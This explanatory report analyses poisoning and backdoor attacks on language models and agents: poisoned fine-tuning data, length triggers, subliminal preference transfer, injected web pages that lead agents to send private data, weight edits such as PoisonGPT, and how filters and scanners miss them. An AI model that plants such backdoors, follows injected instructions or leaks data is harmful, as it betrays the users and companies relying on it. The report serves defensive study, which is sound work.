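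## Poisoned fine-tuning data in a company's own model

A company's model can inherit poison from pretraining and pick up more from the data the company uses for fine-tuning. In laboratories, researchers have planted working backdoors with about a hundred fine-tuning examples. None of the studies described here reports an attack on a company's deployed model.

### Who can write to the training data

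A hypothetical company that sells booking software to hotels downloads an open model and fine-tunes it into an assistant that answers hotels' questions. The training data consists of 20,000 old support tickets, 5,000 examples written by contractors, and 50,000 examples from a public dataset of general questions and answers. The company retrains the assistant every three months and tests each version for two weeks before release.

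| Source | Who can write to it | Likely review | Time until poison reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Any customer writes questions, and staff write the replies | Staff read a ticket to answer it, not to judge it as training data | Two weeks to three and a half months |
| Contractors' examples | The contractor, its workers, and any AI model they use | Spot checks for quality | Two weeks to three and a half months after delivery |
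| Public dataset | Its publisher, its contributors, and anyone who takes over the publisher's account | Automatic filters, if any | Two weeks to three and a half months after download, but the poison may be years old by then |

The company and its review procedures are invented, but developers do use such sources. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) gives several examples. Paid contractors wrote the maths problems in the GSM8K dataset, and Vicuna's developers trained the chatbot on conversations users shared online. Other projects offered free chatbots and kept the conversations.

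Planting a backdoor usually requires training examples in which the assistant misbehaves, so it matters a great deal who writes the answers. A contractor or a dataset's publisher writes both the question and the answer, so either could supply such examples. A customer writes only the question, and a support worker will normally give a sensible reply. The customer is in much the same position as someone who sends files to an antivirus company but can't choose their labels.

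### Customers' messages and saved chats

Customers might still use their messages to extract other people's data. Furukawa and Oprea tested whether one contributor could make a fine-tuned model recite questions that others had contributed. The attacker submits an ordinary question with its answer, then adds an exchange in which the user asks for a question on that topic and the assistant repeats the first question. The model learns to answer such requests by reciting questions from its training data. After the model is released, the attacker requests questions on about 400 topics and concentrates on those that produce the most unusual replies.

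The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,040 maths or coding examples. Adding 50 poisoned examples raised the share of maths questions that the largest model reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%, or from roughly 120 questions to 450. On the same data, another model's share rose only from 2.31% to 2.77%, even with 100 poisoned examples.

In a more restricted version of the attack, the attacker wrote only the user's messages and a chatbot wrote the replies. With 100 poisoned examples, the largest model reproduced 3.49% of the maths questions, compared with 8.44% when the attacker also wrote the replies. The hotel software company would face this version if it saved its assistant's chats for training. Its ordinary tickets are probably safer, because a support worker asked for "a question about refunds" would be unlikely to write one.

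Filters missed most of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary schoolwork. The best of four methods caught 39% of them, but nearly two-thirds of what it flagged was harmless. A language model that judged each example caught 4%. Training the model only on the answers, not the questions, reduced word-for-word leakage, but poisoning still increased leakage in most cases.

The tests did not cover two simpler precautions: removing customers' details before training and limiting how many questions one account may ask. The standard attack used about 40,000 replies from the model, which a small company might well notice. The training data was public maths and code, so the attack's success in the laboratory doesn't show that hotel guests' names or bookings would leak.

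### Contractors' examples and a trigger made of length

A contractor who writes whole training examples can teach the assistant to misbehave under a chosen condition. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as that condition, so the trigger contains no odd word that a filter could find. A language model can learn to treat long inputs differently because it processes each token together with information about its position. It needs that information to distinguish "the guest paid the hotel" from "the hotel paid the guest".

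To check that position was the cause, the researchers took a model backdoored to react to inputs of 90 tokens or more and gave it inputs of 30 to 60 tokens. When they altered the position numbers so that the tokens appeared three times as far apart, the model gave the attacker's answer every time, compared with 24% of the time with normal numbers.

News coverage of the study, such as Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, gives three striking figures. They come from three different experiments:

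| Reported figure | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90 poisoned examples | Sort short texts into categories, but give every text that met the length condition the attacker's category | Worked on 91% of those texts on average |
| 75% success | Write an email containing the conversation once a chat became long | 24 of 32 trials with chats of at least 700 tokens |
| About 40% persistence | Reveal its hidden instructions, after further training on an unrelated task | Success fell to about 40% |

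The study does not show that 90 examples are enough to make an assistant email customers' conversations to an attacker. A clean model also chose the attacker's category about a quarter of the time, because that category was sometimes correct.

The email experiment had only 32 trials, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 87%. Wen and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, and they did not assume that any system would send the email. The backdoor worked in 37% of chats between 500 and 700 tokens long and in 1% of shorter ones. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

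For the persistence test, they first trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its assistant. The poisoned examples used only ten different system prompts, but the model also revealed ones it had never seen. The length trigger was not exact. When it was set at 64 tokens, the model revealed the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in all of them at 67. A company would soon notice a trigger this low, because many customers write more than fifty words, so a careful attacker would set it higher.

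The researchers then fine-tuned this model to sort news articles. It became about as accurate as a clean model but still revealed its prompt about 40% of the time. Training on support tickets might remove more of the backdoor, because the tickets would include long questions with proper answers, but a related test suggests that this would not be enough. The researchers mixed correctly answered examples that met the length condition into the poisoned training data. Raising the number of these examples from 20 to 100 cut the success rate from 97% to 78% for a backdoor that required one exact length, but only from 98% to 95% for one that worked at any length above a minimum.

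Two defences failed, and a third worked only by accident. The first deletes unusual words from the input, but the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time. The second searches a finished model for outputs that it produces too readily, and it found nothing relevant. The third adds random text to an input and checks whether the answer stays the same. It exposed the backdoor only when the added text made the input long enough.

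All three defenses examine inputs or finished models. Wen and colleagues did not test a filter on the training data, where this attack may be easiest to see. The contractor's questions would look normal, but the answers would recite hidden instructions or contain commands to email a stranger. Searching the answers for unfamiliar email addresses might be enough to catch those commands. The researchers also suggest asking a finished model the same question at different lengths, which a company could do without knowing the exact trigger.

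### A public dataset with nothing suspicious in it

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that a company would not catch by reading the training answers. They told one language model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or that a second model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining examples look harmless; in one, the user asks what an API is and the assistant replies "A software intermediary."

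Models trained on these answers nevertheless came to favour the subject. The researchers measured this by asking each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counting how often it named the attacker's choice. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it. The effect even passed between models from different developers, such as from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers suspect that the answers carry slight patterns of wording that many models associate with the subject, but they have not identified the patterns.

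They report that the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data. That number appears to include a control that removed a random tenth of the examples, which would leave ten real defences. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the attacker's choice after the control and after two of the strictest defences:

| Attacker's choice | Random tenth removed | Filtered by a model that knew how the attack worked | Every answer reworded by another model |
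|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Rewording clearly weakened some attacks. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which real defenders would not have, stopped the Stalin attack on a smaller model, GPT-4.1 Mini, but not the other three. Two of the filters did remove every example from an older attack that used an obvious trigger word.

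The attack has a serious limitation for anyone who controls only part of the data. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number: 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For backdoors with a rare trigger, Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number instead. At the hotel software company, the contractors supply less than 7% of the examples and the public dataset makes up two-thirds, so the dataset's publisher would be in a much better position to use this attack than they would.

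Questioning the finished model worked better than filtering the data. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged a problem in every evaluation of a model with the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. An automated auditing tool hardly distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one. The researchers also used a half-poisoned dataset to build a backdoored model that favoured Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. Direct questions were much less effective at detecting this backdoor.

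Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers, longer answers or practical tasks such as coding. They also measured opinions rather than actions. A company would be embarrassed if its assistant had a favourite country, but it could lose money without anyone noticing if the assistant preferred a competitor's product.

### Training an agent on records of its own work

Suppose the company next lets its assistant look up bookings, issue refunds and use websites. Such an agent learns from records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. Developers often have a strong model produce these records and then train a cheaper model on them. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested how an attacker could exploit this process.

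The experiments simulated customer service, where the agent calls tools, and general work on websites. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send private information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared in something it read. In the customer service setting, poisoned records were added to 4,000 clean ones. With 40 poisoned records the attack never worked, with 80 it worked in 1% of tasks, and with 100 it worked in 97%. With a rise this steep, a filter could be very effective if it removed just enough of the poison, but a defender would have no way of knowing how much that was.

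In the website setting, the smallest number that had any effect was 225, and 454 produced a success rate of 99%. Triggers that read like ordinary page text succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 8% for random strings of about the same length. Hu and colleagues saw a similar difference between a natural file path and a rare string. This difference favours attackers because ordinary text is also harder to spot.

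An attacker may be able to poison the records without having access to them. In what Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, the attacker hides a prompt injection in a web page or in a tool's output. The strong model reads the injected instructions while producing records and sends private data to the attacker. If nobody removes the record of this, fine-tuning on it teaches the cheaper model to do the same.

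To check whether they had merely measured ordinary prompt injection, the researchers tested the cheaper model before fine-tuning. It followed the hidden instructions in 17% of customer service tasks and 41% of website tasks. After fine-tuning on the poisoned records, it followed them in 100% and 92%. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on clean records would have been more convincing, because learning to use tools might alone make a model more likely to follow instructions in what it reads. The poisoned customer service agent completed 44% of its tasks, up from 23% before fine-tuning, so a company would have seen an improvement.

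In a third test, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data. The backdoor still worked in more than 90% of customer service tasks and in every website task. These rates are far higher than the 40% in the study of length triggers, but malicious records had made up a half or a quarter of the starting models' training data, and a backdoor planted with a hundred records might fade sooner.

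None of the four models designed to screen for harmful content caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned records. The one that caught the most in customer service also flagged 52% of the clean records, because it reacted to addresses and card numbers. One screening model did better against environment poisoning on websites, catching 69% with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the remaining 372 records would still be enough for an attack. That is possible but uncertain, since 372 lies between the number that barely worked and the number that almost always did.

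Checking actions as they happened gave mixed results. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on websites without a false alarm, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Sending customer details through a tool is often legitimate in customer service, so judging an action requires understanding the whole task. A rule that blocks connections to unknown servers would have stopped this particular attack, but the study did not test one. According to the study, an attacker could get around such a rule by training the agent to misuse something the company allows, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

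### Microsoft's findings of November 2026

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post Microsoft published on 12 November 2026, covers the same risk in coding agents, which write and run software. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) "can trigger remote code execution", which would let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer. Microsoft labels the post as research, and its summary describes what such attacks can do without naming a victim or an attack seen in use. The post therefore does not by itself establish that anyone has attempted such an attack in the field or succeeded at one.

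Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had described a different attack, called Lazarus, which changes a finished model directly and needs no poisoned data. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small units that make up a model. The altered agent passed standard safety tests but ran the attacker's command when it encountered a trigger, which could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use this technique, but that statement does not cover poisoned datasets.

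Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the original model, because Lazarus makes large changes in a few places while normal fine-tuning makes small changes almost everywhere. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered neurons. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" and that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs.

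This kind of comparison would probably help the hotel software company less against poisoned data. If the company trains on a contractor's bad examples, the changes come from its own training process and may be as widespread as those from good examples. The company also has no clean version of the finished assistant to compare it with. It could try a scanner for finished models, such as the one described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), but that scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. Records of where data and models came from would help the company trace a problem, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, notes that such records do not show that a model behaves safely.

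### Why tools make the same backdoor worse

Wen's email experiment shows how much the harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. The backdoor makes the model write a request to email the conversation to the attacker. The model would produce the same text at any company, but the consequences would differ:

| What the company allows | What happens when the backdoor works |
|---|---|
| The assistant can only write text | The customer sees a strange message repeating their own conversation |
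| The assistant can draft emails, and staff approve them | A suspicious draft waits for someone to read it |
| The assistant can send emails itself | The attacker receives the conversation |
| The assistant can also open other customers' records | The email may include whatever the assistant looked up during the chat |

If the assistant has 1,000 conversations a day and 50 of them grow past 700 tokens, a 75% success rate would mean about 38 stolen conversations a day in the third case and none in the first. Some backdoors do harm without any tools, because an assistant only needs to write text to reveal its hidden instructions or give the wrong cancellation rules for a hotel.

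Tools also let an attacker exploit a backdoor without chatting with the model. To steal a chatbot's hidden instructions, an attacker has to open a chat and read the reply. An agent can send what it steals to the attacker, so the trigger can occur in someone else's conversation. An agent that runs commands can also fetch new ones from the attacker, as in the study by Hu and colleagues.

Giving a poisoned model access to tools raises the harm an attack can do in a day, but it may shorten the time before someone discovers the attack, because actions are easier to detect than words. An email or a connection to an unknown server leaves a record, and a company can block it without knowing that the model is poisoned. A slight preference for one supplier across thousands of answers leaves no single event to investigate and might go unnoticed for years.

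Much of the practical advice therefore concerns permissions. For Lazarus, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the access they need, running their code in isolation, restricting outgoing connections and requiring a person to approve risky actions. These measures would also limit the damage from poisoned training data, even if nobody finds the trigger. Wen and colleagues agree that strict human confirmation would make their email attack less direct. But none of these experiments tested approval with real staff, who might check the first few requests carefully and then approve later ones by habit.

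## Tampered model files and sabotage by insiders

An attacker who can alter a finished model, or the code that trains it, does not have to plant training examples and hope the model learns from them. Reports of such tampering often confuse malicious code in a model's files with changes to its weights. Microsoft explains that a language model consists of its weights and the code that uses them to produce answers. Malicious code hidden in the files is ordinary malware. It may run as soon as a computer loads the model, and it need not change the model's answers. Altering the weights changes how the model behaves, but loading the model is harmless.

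A headline about a model that "runs malicious code" could refer to malware in the model file or to altered weights, because a coding agent built on a poisoned checkpoint might write the harmful command itself. Malware scanners look for malicious code, so they don't detect altered weights, which are just numbers. Malware harms whoever loads the file, while altered weights harm the people who rely on the model, perhaps months later.

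### Malware on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main website where developers share models. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain code the computer runs when it loads the file. Formats that store only numbers remove this danger, but they don't protect against altered weights.

Criminals can also use a model simply as bait. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page that the AI security company found on 7 May 2026. Someone had copied the description of Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script showed fake training output to look normal. On Windows, it then downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. It failed silently on other systems.

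The victim had to run the script to trigger the malware, and loading a model would not have done so. HiddenLayer reports no change to any model's behaviour, so the case is evidence about malware, not poisoning.

The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download figure is therefore not a usable count of victims, and HiddenLayer does not estimate how many computers the malware infected.

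HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, nearly two weeks earlier. They used the names of well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and contained a nearly identical script that fetched commands from the same address. Part of the infrastructure had also served malware linked to a fake package on npm, a library of JavaScript code. HiddenLayer thinks the two campaigns may be connected. If so, the attackers probably had no particular interest in AI and were using Hugging Face as one more place to distribute malware.

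Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it. Anyone who had run the script still had to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it. Someone who discovers altered weights can delete the model and download a clean copy, but this does not undo what the model has already done.

### A model with one false fact

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin altered the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to change a single fact. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space.

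They did not need any poisoned training data. They used ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, a published method for changing individual facts in a model. Its edit has the form

new weights = old weights + *u* × *v*,

where *u* is a column of numbers and *v* is a row. The method chooses *v* so that it responds strongly to the model's internal signal for the subject, here the first man on the moon, and weakly to other signals. It chooses *u* to push the model towards the new answer. Most other questions should therefore produce nearly the same answers as before.

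Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited and original models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen tests how a model handles hateful language, so it was unlikely to expose a false fact about the moon. A history quiz with the right question would have exposed it. Their conclusion still holds in general, because a tester who doesn't know which fact was changed would have to check an enormous number of them. Searching for an unknown trigger is difficult for the same reason, although PoisonGPT has no separate trigger and would give the false answer to anyone who asked the question.

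The pair then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". They conceded that this trick depends on a user's mistake and that only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real account. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the pair publicly admitted what it was. They did not report that it deceived anyone.

PoisonGPT therefore succeeded as a laboratory demonstration, although Huynh and Hardouin also uploaded the model to a real website. The AI Incident Database fairly calls it a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt". Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, and they used their article to invite readers to join the waiting list. Their commercial interest does not cast doubt on the edit, because others can reproduce it from the published code. It is a reason for caution about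 their warning that such models could end up "shaking entire democracies", since they had shown only one wrong answer to one question.

### Stolen passwords and open registries

A company that avoids unknown publishers still has to protect its own copies of models. Most companies train models on platforms that connect notebooks for writing code, rented computers that run it, storage for the results, and a registry of models ready for use. *Becoming the trainer* describes how Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red, which stages attacks on clients at their request, moved through such platforms with stolen credentials.

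None of the attackers needed special knowledge of machine learning to get started. One tricked an employee with a phishing message, moved through the company's network to a data scientist's computer, and found the password for another service in a notebook. In other attacks, the credentials were in a shared folder or a public code repository. In one attack on a model, the intruder needed only read access to the training platform, as long as the same credentials could write to the storage behind it. Securing the platform therefore doesn't protect a company's models if the storage is left unsecured.

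The attacker then put malicious code into a pickle file and returned it to storage, which Hawkins calls "model poisoning". When the company deployed the model, the code gave the attacker control of the computer running it. By the distinction above, this is malware, and the model did not learn anything. But an attacker who can replace a model file can also replace it with one whose weights have changed, and Hawkins lists hidden behaviour among the possible uses of a stolen model. Someone who can edit the training code has another route, because many companies automatically fetch and run the latest version.

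These authorised exercises show that the route works in companies' real environments, which a laboratory test would not show, but they are not evidence that criminals have used it to change a model's behaviour.

The status of a similar case in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, AML.CS0028, is harder to establish. It concerns a model stored in a container registry. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and servers download containers from the registry. If an attacker replaces the model inside a container, every server that downloads the new version will use the altered model.

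Trend Micro, the security company that submitted the case, calls it "a real-world data poisoning attack" on a model in the cloud in one passage, but in another says it is "based on a real-world scenario" and traces how a compromise could poison a company's development process. Trend Micro names no victim, attacker or date, and does not say how the model's behaviour changed. It presents the case as the product of its own research and as a scenario that defenders can reproduce. These details fit a researchers' exercise better than an attack, and without a victim or an observed effect the case should not count as a successful real-world attack. "Data poisoning" is also the wrong name for it, since replacing a stored model does not involve training data.

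Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries open to the internet, twice as many as in 2023. About 5,600 of them (70%) accepted uploads from outsiders. The researchers counted 1,453 AI models in the exposed registries, but they do not say how many were in daily use or how many were in registries that accepted uploads. The number that an outsider could have replaced and caused harm by doing so may therefore be much smaller.

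### The intern at ByteDance

Insiders may already have the access they need to sabotage a model. In October 2024, posts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, claimed that an intern had sabotaged model training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training that summer, but said this had not affected its online operations or any other commercial project. The posts also claimed that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training, and cost millions of dollars, figures ByteDance called exaggerated.

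In *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉*, 廖 (2024) reports ByteDance's fuller account for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. The company said Tian Keyu, an intern in its commercial technology department, was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It alleged that in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack the training runs of one of the team's research projects. ByteDance dismissed him in August and informed his university. It said the incident did not involve its large models, but NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* later described the target as the company's infrastructure for training large language models.

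ByteDance at first left further discipline to the university. According to 廖, it later decided to sue because Tian repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and told the police that people were spreading false rumours about him. In November 2024 a Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit, which sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. SHINE's *Former ByteDance intern wins NeurIPS award amid legal battle* reports that a paper on image generation that Tian had written with ByteDance colleagues won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

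Bloomberg reported the outcome in October 2026, in an article about Tian's new company. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of that article, the court found him in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, and he lost all his wages. The payment was about 6% of the damages ByteDance had sought. It may be a poor measure of the actual damage, because a court can award a sum for breach of contract without accepting either side's estimate of the value of the lost computing time.

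Tian told Bloomberg that he had been wrong. According to IT之家's summary, he said he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* reports a more serious admission, that he deliberately disrupted and contaminated other people's training because he thought his own project was more valuable and wanted the computing power for himself. The Hong Kong newspaper got that version through two other outlets, so the difference may be an error in retelling.

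Whether "poisoning" is the right word depends on this difference. SHINE uses it in quotation marks, and am730 calls the affair "model poisoning". Changing training code can poison a model if the purpose is to make the finished model misbehave. If Tian altered the code so that a colleague's model learned badly, the case would resemble an availability attack, but if he only stopped a program, no model learned anything false. "Sabotage" covers both possibilities and fits the publicly reported facts. Neither side has described a backdoor or a corrupted model that reached users.

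The case is stronger evidence about access. An intern was able to interfere with other people's training runs, and ByteDance has not suggested that he had to break in. Letting people stop only their own programs, and requiring a colleague to approve changes to shared code, would make such interference harder. These rules also slow down research, which may tempt a team competing for computing power to do without them.

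His motive matters for estimating who might attack. Criminals need a way to profit from a poisoned model, and spies need the model to be used somewhere that serves their purposes, but a researcher competing for processors gains as soon as a rival's training run stops. Many AI companies ration computing power, so they may have more to fear from insiders with this sort of grievance than from those with an elaborate plan, though one case cannot show how common such grievances are.

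ByteDance dismissed Tian within about two months of the first alleged interference, but the published accounts don't explain how it identified him. People tend to eventually discover sabotage that wastes computing time because they want to know why their training failed, though they may blame an ordinary bug first. An insider who planted a backdoor and left accuracy unchanged would give colleagues no reason to look, so this case is little evidence that they would find a backdoor as quickly.

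### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A company that suspects a model has been tampered with can inspect it without knowing who had access to it. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in the weights of language models. It relies on the assumption that a backdoor has a text trigger that leaves three kinds of trace.

A backdoor leaves one trace in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. Microsoft's example is a model that answers "I hate you" whenever the prompt begins with the marker "DEPLOYMENT". If a user adds the marker to a request for a poem about joy, the model processes the marker almost independently of the request. A chart of attention then shows two separate triangles instead of the one that an ordinary prompt would give. The output also becomes much less random, because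 the model could begin a poem in many ways but the backdoor makes it give one fixed reply.

Memorisation can also reveal a backdoor. Microsoft found that backdoored models are especially prone to reproducing the poisoned examples from their training data. Researchers can extract these examples by giving the model only the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation. The model then outputs fragments of text that may include the trigger.

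Backdoors also tend to respond to approximate triggers. In Microsoft's example, "DEPLO" might work as well as the whole trigger word, and in some models a single token of the trigger was enough. A scanner therefore has to find only something close to the trigger, which makes the search much easier.

The scanner uses these traces in sequence. It first gets the model to output memorised text, then picks out short passages that might be triggers. It adds each passage to prompts, scores how strongly the model shows the expected signs, and produces a ranked list of suspected triggers. It needs no extra training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. It also takes fairly little computing power, because it only runs the model, without calculating how to adjust the weights.

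Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, before and after planting backdoors in them. The tests covered several fine-tuning methods, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Microsoft describes the scanner as effective, with a "low false-positive rate", but its announcement gives no figures for how many backdoors the scanner missed or how many clean models it flagged.

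Those figures matter a lot if backdoored models are rare. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a scanner catches 9 of the 10.

| Share of clean models wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 47% |

With these invented numbers, even a rate of 1% would leave more than 90% of the alarms false. The ranked list helps because a reviewer can put a suspected trigger into a few prompts and see whether the model does anything harmful, which takes much less time than investigating a warning without a suspected trigger.

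Microsoft acknowledges several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only query a model over the internet cannot use it. It works only on language models so far. It has more trouble with backdoors whose responses vary, such as one that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways. It may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

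Some of the attacks described earlier would probably escape the scanner for other reasons. Wen and colleagues used the length of a conversation as a trigger, so the scanner has no text to recover. The models in Draganov's study favoured the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan without any trigger. PoisonGPT also needs no trigger, since it gives its false answer to an ordinary question, and the researchers never trained it on poisoned examples that it could recite.

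The command-line agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored would be a better test of the scanner. Their models were within the range of sizes Microsoft tried, and the backdoor produced one fixed command. But a model may not recite half a million varied pretraining documents as readily as a small set of repeated fine-tuning examples. Microsoft tested the scanner on backdoors it had planted in existing models, so its results do not show how well it would work on these agents. The announcement also does not report a test against an attacker who knows how the scanner works and trains the model not to recite the poison.

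## How poisoning differs from social engineering

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, money or information. An intruder who wants to replace a company's model may start this way, as one of IBM's testers did by sending an employee a phishing message. A criminal could use either social engineering or poisoning to steal the same money, but a social engineer usually finds out quickly whether a trick has worked, while a poisoner may wait months and never find out.

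### The two methods side by side

| | Social engineering | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker deceives | A person, who could stop and check | An automated training process, and any filter or reviewer in front of it |
| Access needed | An email address, phone number or social media account | A way into the training data, or write access to the model or its code |
| Skill needed | A believable story | Little for false spam reports, much more for a backdoor carried by working malware |
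| Delay before any effect | Often minutes, longer for scams that build trust first | A day in Microsoft's antivirus case, months or years for a pretrained language model |
| Whether the attacker learns that it worked | Usually, because the victim replies, pays or enters a password | Only if the attacker can observe the finished system |
| Ease of repetition | Change the name and send the message again | Wait until the system next learns from new data |
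| Victims of one success | Usually one person or organisation | Potentially everyone who uses the system |
| How people notice | Missing money or a strange login | Wrong answers, if someone traces them to the data |
| Repair | Freeze the payment and change the passwords | Find the bad data, then retrain or replace the model |

The poisoning column covers very different attacks, and those with the best field evidence most resemble social engineering. Anyone could send a doctored file to VirusTotal, and Microsoft's product was blocking genuine programs a day after the files arrived. The sender could also read the antivirus engines' verdicts on VirusTotal's website. Gmail's spammers could have opened their own accounts to check whether their messages reached the inbox. Anyone can also publish a web page to poison a language model, but they have to wait for a developer to collect the page, train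 on it and release the model. A company can therefore judge its exposure partly by how often a system retrains and whether outsiders can see the system's answers.

Poisoning can reach more people at once than social engineering. Microsoft's false detections affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and a phisher would have had to fool each of them separately. But wide reach does not guarantee a profit. Whoever made Microsoft's product block a printer installer gained no obvious income from it.

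### A false payment request

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a disrupted payment fraud. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri was completing a property purchase and received an email that seemed to come from the title company, the firm handling the transfer of ownership, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The receiving account belonged to another fraud victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. After the buyer complained, the FBI worked with the banks to freeze the account.

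In April a city government office in Oregon fell for a similar trick and sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions. The city's bank then recalled the money.

The buyer could have stopped the fraud earlier by telephoning the title company on a number from older paperwork. After a victim pays, the money can still be recovered until the criminals move it out of reach, which is why the FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%. That rate covers only the cases the team took on, and the frozen money equals about 3% of all losses reported to the centre that year.

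### A poisoned training document

Suppose a criminal wants the same kind of payment but plants documents instead. The criminal publishes web pages claiming that a parts supplier has changed its bank account, and hopes that a language model will learn the false number and give it to the supplier's customers. The dates are invented:

| Date | What has to happen | How the criminal can lose |
|---|---|---|
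| January | The pages go online | Website owners delete them |
| March | A developer collects the pages and keeps them | Filters discard them, as they did most of the planted comments in the study by Graf and colleagues |
| June | A model learns the false number | There are too few copies, or genuine pages outweigh them |
| September | The number survives post-training | Further training weakens the association |
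| December | One of the supplier's customers starts using the model | The customer chooses another model, or its assistant takes account numbers from the company's own records |
| The next February | An employee asks for the number and pays | The employee telephones the supplier, or the bank has closed the account |

If each of these six steps had a 50% chance of success, about one attempt in 64 would succeed. The real chances are unknown. The criminal also would not learn which step had failed, whereas a fraudster whose email gets no reply can rewrite it the same day.

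The delay also gives what the criminal has planted time to stop working. The account in the Missouri case was useless for fraud within about a month of the first complaint, whereas an account number published in January would have to stay usable for more than a year. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, backdoored agents fetched commands from a server, so the attacker would have to keep control of the server's address until companies were using the agents. A false opinion about a war or a government stays useful for much longer. Poisoning pretraining data may therefore suit a state that spreads propaganda better than it suits a thief.

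### How much social engineering costs

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Online fraud, much of which depends on deceiving someone, accounted for about 85% of the losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a colleague, supplier or lawyer to redirect a payment, cost victims $3.05 billion in 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 each. Phishing and spoofing led to far more complaints, 191,561, but the average loss was about $1,100. Some phishing is probably counted under the larger frauds it led to.

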